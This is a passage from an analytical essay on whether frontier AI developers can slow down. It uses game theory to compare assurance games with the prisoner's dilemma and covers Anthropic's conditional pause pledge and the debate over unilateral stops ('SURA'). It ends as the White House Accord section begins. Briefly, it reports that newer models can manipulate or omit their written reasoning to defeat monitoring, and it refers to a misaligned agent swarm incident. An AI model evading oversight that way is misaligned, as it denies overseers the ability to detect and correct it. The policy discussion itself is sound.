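A now prefers restraint if B restrains itself, because 5 is better than 3, but A still prefers to race if B races. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable, and which one happens depends on what each side expects the other to do.

If A thinks that B will restrain itself with probability q, A expects a payoff of 5q from restraint and 1 + 2q from racing, so restraint is better for A whenever q is above one third. In the prisoner's dilemma, A expects 3q from restraint and 2 + 2q from racing, so racing is better for A however much it trusts B.

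The difference between the two games matters for verification, which means checking that the other side is keeping to an agreement. In an assurance game, good enough verification solves the problem by itself. In a prisoner's dilemma it doesn't, because even if an inspector proves that B has stopped, A still gets 4 by continuing and only 3 by stopping.

Verification can still help in a prisoner's dilemma if cheats are punished. A fine worth more than 1 point would remove A's reason to race while B holds back. Retaliation might also work if the game is repeated. With the payoffs above, compared with mutual restraint, a cheat gains 1 point per round until the other side finds out and starts racing too, then loses 1 point per round. Quick detection therefore makes cheating a net loss for anyone who cares enough about later rounds. But if a few months of secret self-improvement could decide the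 whole contest, there would be no later rounds in which to retaliate.

Even an assurance game becomes difficult with many players. Suppose that ten developers have the payoffs above, and that a single racer is enough to spoil restraint for the others. Restraint is then worthwhile for a developer only if it believes there is at least a one-third chance that all nine others will comply. If the nine decide independently, each must be about 88.5% likely to comply. Restraint is just worthwhile at 90%, but at 85% all ten would race, even though they would all prefer that nobody did.

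### Which game developers are playing

The payoffs in these tables are illustrations, and people who study AI races disagree about the real ones. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats international competition as a prisoner's dilemma. It measures a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. A country that pauses alone becomes less secure, so every country cuts safety to the minimum. The reasoning is valid, but under this formula a disaster that killed everyone would not lower any country's security. The paper assumes that governments care more about falling behind than about losing control of AI. That may be true of some governments, but it doesn't give them a reason to think that way.

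Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the case for racing to build superintelligence undermines itself. Its supporters assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. But if they are right about the advantage, a rival might go to war to stop a state from gaining it, and the winner of the race might lose control of the system or see its own democracy weakened. A state that puts survival first should therefore prefer cooperation, provided it can trust the other side.

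*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a normal and an accelerated programme. If the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risks, the countries tend to accelerate. If the risks seem larger, cooperation becomes more stable, although they may accelerate anyway.

If the danger is small enough, there is no dilemma. In the game from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, two players who always play safe can expect 59 points each. Two who never do can expect 68, before allowing for the chance that they lose everything by playing unsafely. Safe play is better for both only if that chance is above about 13%. Below that, both are right to race, and an agreement to hold back would hurt them. Much of the disagreement about restraint may therefore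 be about how dangerous self-improving AI is, rather than how far people trust their rivals.

The two sides may also be in different positions. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model a leading state and a laggard, and assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Depending on how bad a catastrophe would be, they find four possible situations:

| Situation | Leader | Laggard |
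|---|---|---|
| Safe harmony | Pauses | Pauses |
| Trust | Pauses if it trusts the laggard to pause | Pauses if it trusts the leader to pause |
| Subversion | Pauses | Races |
| Preemption | Races | Races |

Critics of restraint have subversion in mind, where the leader fears a catastrophe and is far enough ahead to be cautious, while the laggard sees a small chance to overtake the leader. Preemption is most likely when the two are almost level. Moderate doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes a pause more attractive to both.

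Roussel and colleagues, two of whom work at the Future of Life Institute, conclude that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest. They also point out that states act on the risk they perceive, so a government that dismisses loss of control as science fiction will behave as if it were in a prisoner's dilemma, whatever the real danger.

Acting on the expectation that a rival will race may also help cause the race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that a country that starts racing gives its rival a reason to race too, so they reject the assumption that the rival will race no matter what. They take no position on what a country should do if that assumption were true, and it might be true of a determined holdout.

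### Anthropic's conditional pledge

In June 2026, Anthropic said it expected that it would "slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and there were a reliable way to verify it. It thinks a meaningful pause would require several well-resourced laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions. They would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides.

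A player in an assurance game would behave this way. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company would do better to continue even after verifying that all its competitors had stopped. Yet Anthropic's account of the competition sounds more like a prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic calls the incentive to quietly defect "enormous", because whoever continues while the others pause could take the lead.

If companies have different payoffs, Anthropic might sincerely prefer a general pause while a competitor would rather exploit it. Verification would reveal that the competitor was racing, so Anthropic's pledge would not apply. That would protect Anthropic from being deceived, but it would not produce a pause.

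The condition also gives any holdout near the frontier a veto. Bostrom and colleagues describe this as the unilateralist's curse in reverse, since one member can block something that requires everyone. If nine other developers each had a 90% chance of complying, independently, the chance that all of them did would be 39%. If only two others counted, it would be 81%. So a great deal depends on who counts as "near the frontier", which the pledge doesn't define. A narrow definition makes a pause more likely but leaves more developers free to catch up while it lasts.

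Anthropic has warned about that danger, and *Racing to the Precipice* shows how it could arise. In its model, when everyone knows every team's capability, the leader's level of safety equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity between them. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.6, the leader runs a 40% risk of disaster. If the second team halves the gap while the leader pauses, the risk rises to 70% when the leader resumes.

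The same result also supports some unilateral restraint. The leader in the model is safer than its rival because it uses its lead to take precautions, and a larger lead lets it take more. Anthropic's warning is therefore a good reason for a leader not to slow down so much that it falls behind, but a poor reason not to slow down at all. Anthropic notes that one laboratory could pause immediately, but thinks this would achieve much less and mainly change who is in front.

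Some critics doubt that Anthropic means what it says. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down* quotes the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who thinks Anthropic has its expected stock market flotation in mind and wants people to discuss an option that it doesn't "actually plan to take". David Sacks, a former adviser to President Trump, accused the company of racing ahead despite its own warnings of catastrophe.

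The pledge can't settle that dispute because it requires nothing of Anthropic until its condition is met, and nobody can test it before then. The company's 14-day waiting period is better evidence of sincerity because it applies whatever competitors do, but at present it sets Anthropic back by perhaps only a day or two of progress per model.

The condition may also take a long time to meet. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* calls the proposal an extremely complex form of arms control. Anthropic largely agrees, observing that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos and that earlier verification systems took decades to build. It has promised to help develop verification methods, which is the most useful thing a company in an assurance game can do. If every company only promised to stop once the others had, they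 could all keep that promise without any of them ever stopping.

### What a holdout needs

The claim that one developer is enough applies only to developers that could reach the Singularity. That takes chips, skilled researchers and a lot of money. Roussel and colleagues consider chips and talent so concentrated that they include only two states in their model. They also mention that Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, announced a plan for superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. Most people who would ignore a limit on self-improvement could not raise 1% of that amount.

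So the number of unwilling developers matters less than the number who are also able. If only three of the ten developers in the first example had the means, the chance that at least one capable developer would defect would be 27%, not 65%. A few capable developers are also easier to watch and bargain with.

These requirements may shrink. If AI efficiency keeps growing at Tadepalli's 2.5-fold a year, a holdout with a tenth of the chips needed today would have enough after two and a half years, and one with a hundredth after five. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence with widely available hardware.

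But that rate of improvement depends partly on the developers who would be holding back. If the leaders stopped looking for better methods, or stopped publishing them, a holdout would have to find them itself, with fewer researchers and fewer chips for experiments. That could take much longer than five years. Restraint could also help the holdout, if researchers who disliked the limit left to join it.

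A holdout might catch up faster by stealing a leader's model, or by training its own on the answers that the leader's model gives to customers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies generally reach only the second or third of five security levels, while keeping out the most capable states would require the fifth. A thief would save years of work by taking the best model, but it would still need chips to run that model as a researcher and more chips to train a successor.

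Theft and imitation also make a holdout dependent on the leaders. Copying can bring it close to the frontier but no further, and if the leaders stop training better models, it has nothing better to copy. A developer that has kept up by copying might therefore slow down when the leaders do, even if it doesn't intend to observe the limit.

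## What happens when one developer stops alone

Suppose the leading developer stops all work on more capable AI, and its nearest rival, three months behind, carries on as before. After three months the rival reaches the point where the leader stopped. From then on, it makes each advance three months later than the leader would have. So if nothing else changes, a lone stop delays the frontier by no more than the nearest rival's lag behind the leader, however long the stop lasts.

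A pause shorter than the lag delays the frontier by its own length at most, and it uses up the same amount of the leader's head start. With more than two developers, the delay depends on who else stops. Suppose that B is one month behind A, and C is six months behind A:

| Who stops | Delay to the frontier |
|---|---|
| A | 1 month |
| B | None |
| A and B | 6 months |

Developer B gains no time by stopping alone, but if developer A has already stopped, B stopping too adds five months. Someone can therefore think that stopping alone is nearly useless and still consider a joint stop well worth having.

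### Current lags

Amodei wrote in November that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). On that estimate, one American company stopping alone would usually delay the Singularity by a few months at most, and not at all if a rival had already caught up.

Chinese developers are not far behind either. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model with downloadable weights, trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. The real gap may be wider, because Raschka compared benchmark scores of public models and the leading companies keep some of their models private.

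Taken literally, these figures imply that if every American company stopped, the frontier would fall back by about three months, hardly more than if only one did. But that assumes the developers behind them could keep up their pace without anyone ahead to learn from.

### How a lag can shrink or grow

Trailing developers stay close to the leader partly by copying, either from leaked code and weights or through distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers). Learning through hiring is harder to prevent, because a researcher who takes no files to a new employer can still tell colleagues there which experiments failed.

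If the leading developer stops, its followers may also slow down, because they can't copy models it never built. Suppose the leader would have reached some dangerous threshold in 12 months. A rival three months behind takes three months to match the leader's last model by copying it, then continues on its own at half the leader's speed. It needs another 24 months to cover the remaining ground, so it reaches the threshold after 27 months. The stop therefore delays the threshold by 15 months, five times the rival's original lag.

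Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that America's real edge over China is having about nine times as much computing power for AI, rather than a research lead of a few months. More chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments at once, and this advantage should grow as AI does more of the research. A Chinese developer that could no longer copy American models would have to continue with far fewer chips. The argument is much weaker when a single American company stops, because its American rivals also have plenty of chips. Parrack also considers the objection that China might pool its chips in one project while American companies could not.

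Stopping alone can also shorten the time rivals need to catch up. If a company dismissed its capabilities researchers, rivals could hire the people best able to help them close the gap. A company that stops alone to gain time therefore has good reason to keep its researchers on staff doing other work, and to guard its models and methods better than before.

### What Anthropic has done alone

Anthropic has slowed down slightly without waiting for other developers. It had planned to begin pretraining its next frontier model in November. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns general patterns from a huge amount of data. On November 30, Amodei announced that it would begin in January instead, a delay of at least six weeks. The company wants the time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Constantin reports that it had already found and fixed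 more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that the 100 or more technical employees now moving to safety work come from pretraining, inference and reinforcement learning (training a model through rewards). These teams advance the frontier of AI capabilities, and several of the most senior capabilities leads are moving too. Moving these people may slow Anthropic more than postponing the training run.

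Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, but Lifland estimates that dangerous capabilities would be delayed by only two or three days. These claims are hard to reconcile if they describe the same thing. If the leader slows down alone for less time than the lag, it loses about as much of its lead as the world gains in time. A three-day gain for the world would therefore take only about three days off Anthropic's research lead. Anthropic may still lose six weeks of sales from a better model, which is a real sacrifice for a company but does little to slow the Singularity.

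The delay is also surprising because, nine months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its promise to make such delays. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research group on AI governance, says that Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which did not depend on what competitors did: the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" when safety work falls behind.

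Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, removed the commitment. It covers a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and external review, and includes recommendations for the whole industry and an appendix of "Commitments Related to Competitors". Anthropic had revised it three more times by the end of May.

Anthropic defended narrowing its safety pledge by arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, quotes this passage and notes that Anthropic had earlier hoped the industry would reach a consensus on the risks. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments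 "if competitors are blazing ahead".

A board member defended the new policy as more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast", but people tie themselves to a mast because they expect to be tempted later. A company about to overtake its rivals will find reasons to go on, and a promise made years earlier was supposed to hold at that moment. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything.

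The policy was always voluntary, as Anthropic (2026) pointed out when it announced the new version, and a promise the company can withdraw is weak protection. The November delay shows that Anthropic will still make some sacrifice on its own. It also shows the limits of relying on the company's discretion, since Anthropic chose when the delay would start, how long it would last and what conditions would end it.

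Some critics see commercial motives in Anthropic's calls for caution. Gary Marcus suggested in June that the company had its flotation in mind. The flotation can't explain the November delay, since Anthropic had already completed it on November 19, raising a record $81 billion, according to Ortutay. Other commercial motives remain possible. In the same essay, Amodei asked Congress to slow the whole industry, and a company at the front loses least from a rule that holds every company in place. A company with $81 billion in new money can also afford a delay better than most. These possible motives don't make the delay insincere, but Anthropic sacrificed fairly little to show its sincerity this way.

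Others oppose slowing down. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, sides with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who dissented in September from calls for a slowdown. Huang also has a commercial interest, since a slowdown would reduce demand for Nvidia's chips.

### Scott Alexander's case against SURA

Many people concerned about AI want the leading companies to go much further than a six-week delay, and to stop whatever their rivals do. The writer Scott Alexander named this position SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness", and attacked it in *Against SURA* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes Alexander's definition. In it, SURA asks three groups to act whether or not they expect the race to go on without them:

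- Companies that take the alignment problem seriously should stop.
- Employees of those companies who take it seriously should quit, even if they work on safety and think their employer better than its competitors.
- Countries that take it seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress.

Alexander adds that SURA comes "with no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway". Alexander himself wants a global pause, which he calls Plan A. Plan C covers everything people might do if they don't get one. In Mowshowitz's summary, his argument runs roughly as follows:

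1. Plan A is the best option, but it probably won't happen.
2. So a large share of the futures in which people survive are ones where Plan C worked.
3. Plan C works better if the companies in the lead care about alignment.
4. SURA takes those companies, and the employees who care most, out of the race.
5. So SURA sacrifices much of the chance of surviving under Plan C to improve the chance of getting Plan A.
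6. It may not even improve the chance of getting Plan A.

Vitalik Buterin's *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) describes how Plan C is supposed to work. The careful companies race now to widen their lead over the careless ones. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, the careful companies agree among themselves to pause and put all their effort into making one system safe. They release it just before the careless companies catch up.

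The lag limit applies to this plan too. The final pause can last only as long as the careful companies' lead over the careless ones. A three-month lead would give them three months for crucial safety work, or less if a rival stole the model. Lifland thinks many years are necessary, and anyone who agrees has to regard Plan C as unlikely to succeed, whether or not SURA would make it worse.

Mowshowitz accepts that a global pause is unlikely and calls this Alexander's strongest point. He disagrees mainly about the fourth and fifth steps. He argues that many of the same actions help with both plans. An extreme version of SURA, carried out in full, could damage Plan C, but he expects a reasonable amount of it to help. The world as a whole should prepare for both, but that doesn't mean every person or company should. One researcher can resign and talk to journalists while another stays and works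 on alignment.

That is a good reply about individuals. It works less well for companies, because only a few are near the frontier. If one of three leading companies stopped, the change would be substantial.

### How much safer the careful developer is

Suppose that a careful developer's AI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless developer's has a 40% chance. If the careful developer carries on, it gets there first and the risk is 20%. If it stops, there is some chance x that its example brings about a general halt, with a remaining risk of 5%. Otherwise the careless developer gets there and the risk is 40%. Stopping is the safer choice only if

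0.05x + 0.40(1 − x) < 0.20,

which means that x has to exceed 57%. Hardly anyone would put it so high. But suppose the careful developer's AI is almost as dangerous as the other, at 38%. Then x has to exceed only about 6%.

These numbers are invented, and the calculation ignores the chance of a halt if the careful developer carries on. But it shows why people who roughly agree about the odds of a global pause can disagree completely about SURA. Alexander thinks it matters a great deal who wins. Bengio rejects the idea that any one company or country has to be first, and writes that none of them is prepared to build AI safely. Mowshowitz is between the two. He respects the view that alignment under Plan C is almost hopeless, though it has not fully convinced him, and he thinks building superintelligence could end in disaster even if somebody solved alignment.

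Decker (2026), in *Three Points on AI Safety*, is the most optimistic of the participants. He sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone for at least the next three years. After that, he thinks companies can reduce the danger by spending more on monitoring or by waiting when something looks risky, but they need a lead and some market power to do so. He argues that if the leaders paused now, they would waste their lead when it was least useful. The AI company Mechanize sponsored his post, though he says it had no influence on his views. His three-year estimate is hard to reconcile with the pace of AI progress in 2026, and anyone who doubts it will see less reason to save the lead for later.

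### Whether it is wrong in itself

Some supporters of SURA don't base their argument on such calculations. Häggström calls it an obvious moral principle that anyone on track to destroy the world should "unconditionally" take any chance to delay or avoid doing so.

On this principle, a gain of a few months is reason enough to stop, so the lag limit is no objection. The principle is less obvious if Alexander is right that careless developers would take over, because a company that stopped would then delay a catastrophe but also make it more likely. The instruction to take any chance of delaying or avoiding it would support both stopping and continuing. Häggström could reply that the careless developers would be to blame for what they did, but that may not be relevant to someone who cares only about whether people survive.

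Buterin also objects to Plan C on moral grounds. He judges a way of acting by asking whether the world would be better if everyone acted that way towards each other, a test he takes from the Golden Rule and Kant. In an old essay that Buterin admires, Alexander recommended "asymmetric weapons", such as logical argument, which work better for people who are right. Buterin argues that Plan C is more like violence, which works equally well for both sides. Any competitor can say "We are the good guys, so we must get there first", and if they all act on it, they create the race they all say they fear. He thinks Plan C is in practice the same as openly racing to dominate the world, but described in politer language.

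Alexander answered that he does favour bargains that benefit everyone. He would most like a pause agreed by governments, and failing that, one agreed among the careful companies. He rejects unilateral surrender if the bargaining fails. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, reproduces this part of the reply, which compares SURA to several other acts. Alexander hates war, but he would not ask Ukraine to surrender or good people to desert its army. He would like every country to give up nuclear weapons, but he doesn't want one country to disarm while its enemies stay armed.

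Pace thinks these comparisons leave out the danger that the better side creates. In one of his own comparisons, Mexican drug cartels arm themselves to overthrow the government, and a group of citizens arms itself to do it first, promising to restore democracy afterwards. He asks whether a government that had stopped the cartels should reward the citizens or arrest them. In another, firing more than 100 nuclear weapons would kill everybody, so a country that builds up an arsenal to forestall a rival becomes a second threat to the world.

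A careful AI company might wipe out humanity by winning the race, whereas a victory by Ukraine's army would not. Pace's comparisons therefore fit better if the company's own AI would be very dangerous, and Alexander's fit better if it would be fairly safe. Buterin's test has a similar weakness: there would be no race if everyone followed SURA, but the test gives little guidance on what to do when some developers certainly won't.

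### A pause on trial

Alexander defines SURA as having no plan for the case where others keep racing. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, argues that the best version of a lone pause does have one. In that version, a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments. It moves the staff to alignment and products, and invites others to join the pause and help improve its terms. If no one else pauses as a result, it resumes training.

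This reverses the order in Anthropic's June pledge, under which others would have to stop before Anthropic did. It also requires a smaller sacrifice than Alexander's version of SURA. If rivals are three months behind, a leader that stops completely for six weeks would lose half its lead but still be in front. Irving adds that a company can define the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, which is much easier than writing a definition that suits several companies.

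Irving disputes the idea that a company would more readily promise to pause if others do than simply pause. He argues that a conditional promise requires the company to act on ambiguous evidence about its competitors' intentions, which companies don't tend to do. His own plan has some of the same trouble. After pausing, the company would have to decide whether a rival's vague statement or partial slowdown counted as following its example, and with its lead shrinking every week, it would have a strong motive to decide that it didn't.

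A six-week trial pause makes the most sense if the companies are in an assurance game, where each would hold back if it trusted the others to. The pause then gives the others evidence that a competitor is willing to hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, where each company does better by continuing whatever the others do, they would use the six weeks to catch up.

### Whether the careful lose influence by stopping

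Amodei believes that Anthropic does more good by competing than it could from outside. He calls the mechanism a "Race to the Top". Other companies can adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, and they copy responsible practices that attract good staff. Published analyses of risk also help outsiders supervise the industry. Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic because of a particular practice. He writes that after a few recruits have done so, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

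Amodei denies that this means building safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI, but he admits that while a leader can do more to raise other developers' standards, being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to safer practices. He thinks the safety standard at the "top" is still far too low to justify this tradeoff. He also worries that job candidates might praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would mislead other companies about what matters to recruits.

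There is decent evidence that practices spread. GovAI notes that safety frameworks of the kind Anthropic wrote in 2023 became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic also committed to embedded evaluators before anyone required it to, and a White House accord has since recommended similar steps for the whole industry. Amodei gives no figures for his examples from recruitment, and he heads the company that benefits.

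These examples show that a frontier company has influence, but not that it has to keep pushing the frontier to have it. In a footnote, Amodei concedes that the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. If Anthropic stopped training new models but kept selling its existing ones, it would keep its customers, staff and reputation for a while. With rivals a few months behind, its products would probably begin to look dated within a year, and it would lose some of its influence as a result. Because the loss would be gradual, it is a strong reason not to stop alone permanently, but hardly a reason not to stop for six weeks.

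Weak commitments can also spread. When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, Mowshowitz reported the natural question of why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic couldn't.

Employees face a similar choice. In October, Bengio (2026) addressed the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He grants that there are real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that outsiders lack. But he thinks safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. As a warning, he describes how his love of the work led him to tell himself for years that the dangers were remote and that somebody else would deal with them.

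Bengio has a plan for those who leave, unlike the people in Alexander's definition. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that is trying to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. He says it lacks time and people, so he is recruiting as well as advising. The plan depends on the race going slowly enough for LawZero to finish, and he doesn't expect sufficient regulation in time.

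People who leave may keep some influence over the companies. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, says he moved from Anthropic to METR because he believes competition leads every frontier company to invest too little in safety. METR's later study inside Anthropic shows that outside evaluators can get close access to a company. But a few good evaluators can't replace a company's whole safety staff, and they can examine only what the company lets them see. If most of the people who worried about safety left, those who stayed would make the decisions. Whether that would matter depends on how often the worried employees win arguments now, and outsiders know very little about that.

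### Whether rivals would speed up

In Decker's account, trailing companies would catch up with a leader that paused, and the industry would then take more risks. The catching up is almost certain, since it follows from the pause, but the extra risk is less certain. A developer newly in first place might take fewer precautions because it is closer to winning, or more because it no longer has anyone to chase. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader that knows every team's position takes more care the larger its lead over the next team. If the most careful company dropped out, the danger would depend on the gap between the next two.

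A rival that already runs all its chips day and night can't speed up much in the first few weeks, but it could over a year if the stopped company's customers, investors and researchers switched to it. The stopped company could prevent some of that by continuing to sell its existing models and keeping its researchers, as in Irving's plan.

Amodei's September essay is the closest thing to a test of how rivals respond. Parekh reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with it by the evening it came out, which is evidence against the view that rivals exploit any sign of hesitation. But they were agreeing that everybody should slow down, which required no sacrifice from them. Anthropic's delay is too recent to have shown how they behave when only one company slows.

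### Whether a stop would move governments

If one developer stopping alone can delay the frontier by only a few months, most of the value of stopping must come from its influence on other developers. No frontier company has ever stopped completely, so the evidence on that influence is indirect.

There are good signs that alarm can move politicians. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes fears of an AI catastrophe as higher than ever after METR reported how much AI had accelerated Anthropic's work. By November 20, California had proposed measures including emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in laboratories, and an updated bill in Congress had recognised self-improving AI as a new category of catastrophic risk. These measures are not law, but no company had to stop development to prompt them. Part of the alarm came from a report that Anthropic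 had let METR prepare, which is a point in favour of staying in the race and being open about it.

If a developer stopped and gave up billions of dollars in revenue, its warnings about AI would be harder to dismiss. Altman and Amodei both told the United Nations Security Council that AI development needs to slow down, in speeches that Bengio calls very similar to his own. He adds that they don't act like leaders who believe they have a choice. A politician who hears a company warn of disaster while it trains the next model may reasonably conclude that the danger can't be very great. Lifland wants a pause partly because it would make the danger more credible to China.

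If a company abandoned a technology that the American government considered vital to national security, the government might also give more support to the companies that carried on. Alexander thinks that SURA would hurt even the chances of a global pause, while Mowshowitz thinks that people who quit the major laboratories and raise the alarm obviously have an effect. Both could be right, because resignations could win public attention, while a company's exit could cost the movement its most powerful ally in Washington.

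Some people who favour restraint also worry that involving the public would be unpredictable or lead to demands for the wrong rules. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks this fear is misplaced. She expects badly designed rules mostly to slow AI down by accident, and she considers the harm from too much regulation tiny compared with the harm from too little. She compares people who worry that a stopped AI industry might never restart to someone on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames for fear of never getting warm again. Amodei, who expects AI to cure most major diseases, would consider a long stop much more harmful than she does.

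## Agreements among companies and rules within one country

If the leading American developers slowed down together, none of them would lose ground to another, but they could still lose ground to a developer outside the group. The lag limit on a lone stop therefore applies to a joint one too, where the lag is the group's lead over its nearest outside competitor.

A group can also slow down without stopping. The table shows how long the outsider would need to catch up if the group starts with a lead equal to three months of progress at its present pace.

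| Group's new pace | If the outsider keeps up the group's old pace | If the outsider manages 70% of it |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 months | Never |
| 70% | 10 months | Never |
| 50% | 6 months | 15 months |
| 0% (a stop) | 3 months | 4.3 months |

In the middle column, the group delays the frontier by three months in every row, and a gentler slowdown only spreads that delay over a longer time. In the last column, the group can drop to 70% of its old pace indefinitely, delaying the frontier by 3.6 months a year without losing any of its lead.

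An American company that slows down alone can't count on gaining much time, because its American rivals could continue at full speed. If every American company slowed down, Chinese developers might have to slow down too, since they have far fewer chips and would have less to copy. A joint slowdown could therefore gain much more time than a lone one, provided the companies all follow through.

### The calls for a slowdown

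On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. Its signatories, who later numbered 1,386, included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. The signatories warned that automated AI research might outrun people's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone. Their only request was that the American government support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

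None of this obliged any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party holding every company to the same rules.

John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed the statement because it helped establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. Such common knowledge helps in an assurance game, where each company prefers to hold back if it expects the others to do the same. But signing is easy, and a company that intended to exploit everyone else's restraint would also welcome a system for slowing the others down. Schulman wanted the laboratories to start designing such mechanisms themselves,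 before the government got involved.

Pachocki went further on September 6. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), he wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". He asked for three things:

- Safety standards that developers must meet before they continue, enforced by outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies.
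- Voluntary slowdowns until those standards exist.
- International coordination as a top priority for governments.

One of his reasons is technical. OpenAI relies heavily on reading its models' written reasoning for signs of bad intentions. Pachocki says this is becoming less dependable because newer models can better manipulate their own reasoning and do more without writing anything down. If a safety standard depended on such monitoring, a developer might no longer be able to meet it, and the slowdown would become a pause.

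Pachocki says OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because he believes it is the only way to stay at the frontier. He adds that he doesn't necessarily think the field as a whole should greatly accelerate this research. The best argument he sees for continuing quickly is that people will need powerful AI to secure computer systems against other AI.

His one commitment is that OpenAI will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". He sets no threshold for when that need arises, which matters because a company that decides for itself whether it must pause can leave the question open. OpenAI's own policy promises a pause in development at a "critical" level of risk. Nolan reports that several outside experts thought the Hugging Face break-in might have crossed that level, but at the time of her article OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had.

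Amodei published his first essay about a week after Pachocki's. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down: AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI, and the Hugging Face incident had shown what a misaligned swarm of agents would do. He urged every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it, since similar but less severe incidents had occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic.

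Anthropic could take only the first of the three steps in his plan by itself, which was to admit outside evaluators. It committed to that step, which lets outsiders verify restraint, but did not yet commit to any limit on speed. Its 14-day waiting period came two months later.

Within a day, the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed with him, according to Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. Martin, a former Treasury official, calls the companies' situation a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. This better describes an assurance game, since assurance would not help in a true prisoner's dilemma.

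But the payoffs may change. Martin points out that AI shares fell in the days after the essay, and that both companies were preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars. If investors punish any company that slows down, managers who sincerely prefer mutual restraint will still face pressure to act like players in a prisoner's dilemma. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, relieved some of that pressure by delaying the company's public offering. He wanted to wait until it could "make confident safety decisions", Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Meanwhile, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, who also expect growth.

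### The White House Accord

On September 29, little more than two weeks after Amodei's essay, the companies had an excellent opportunity to agree on a slowdown when President Trump met AI executives at the White House. There they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were Trump, Amodei, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Sundar Pichai of Google, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta.

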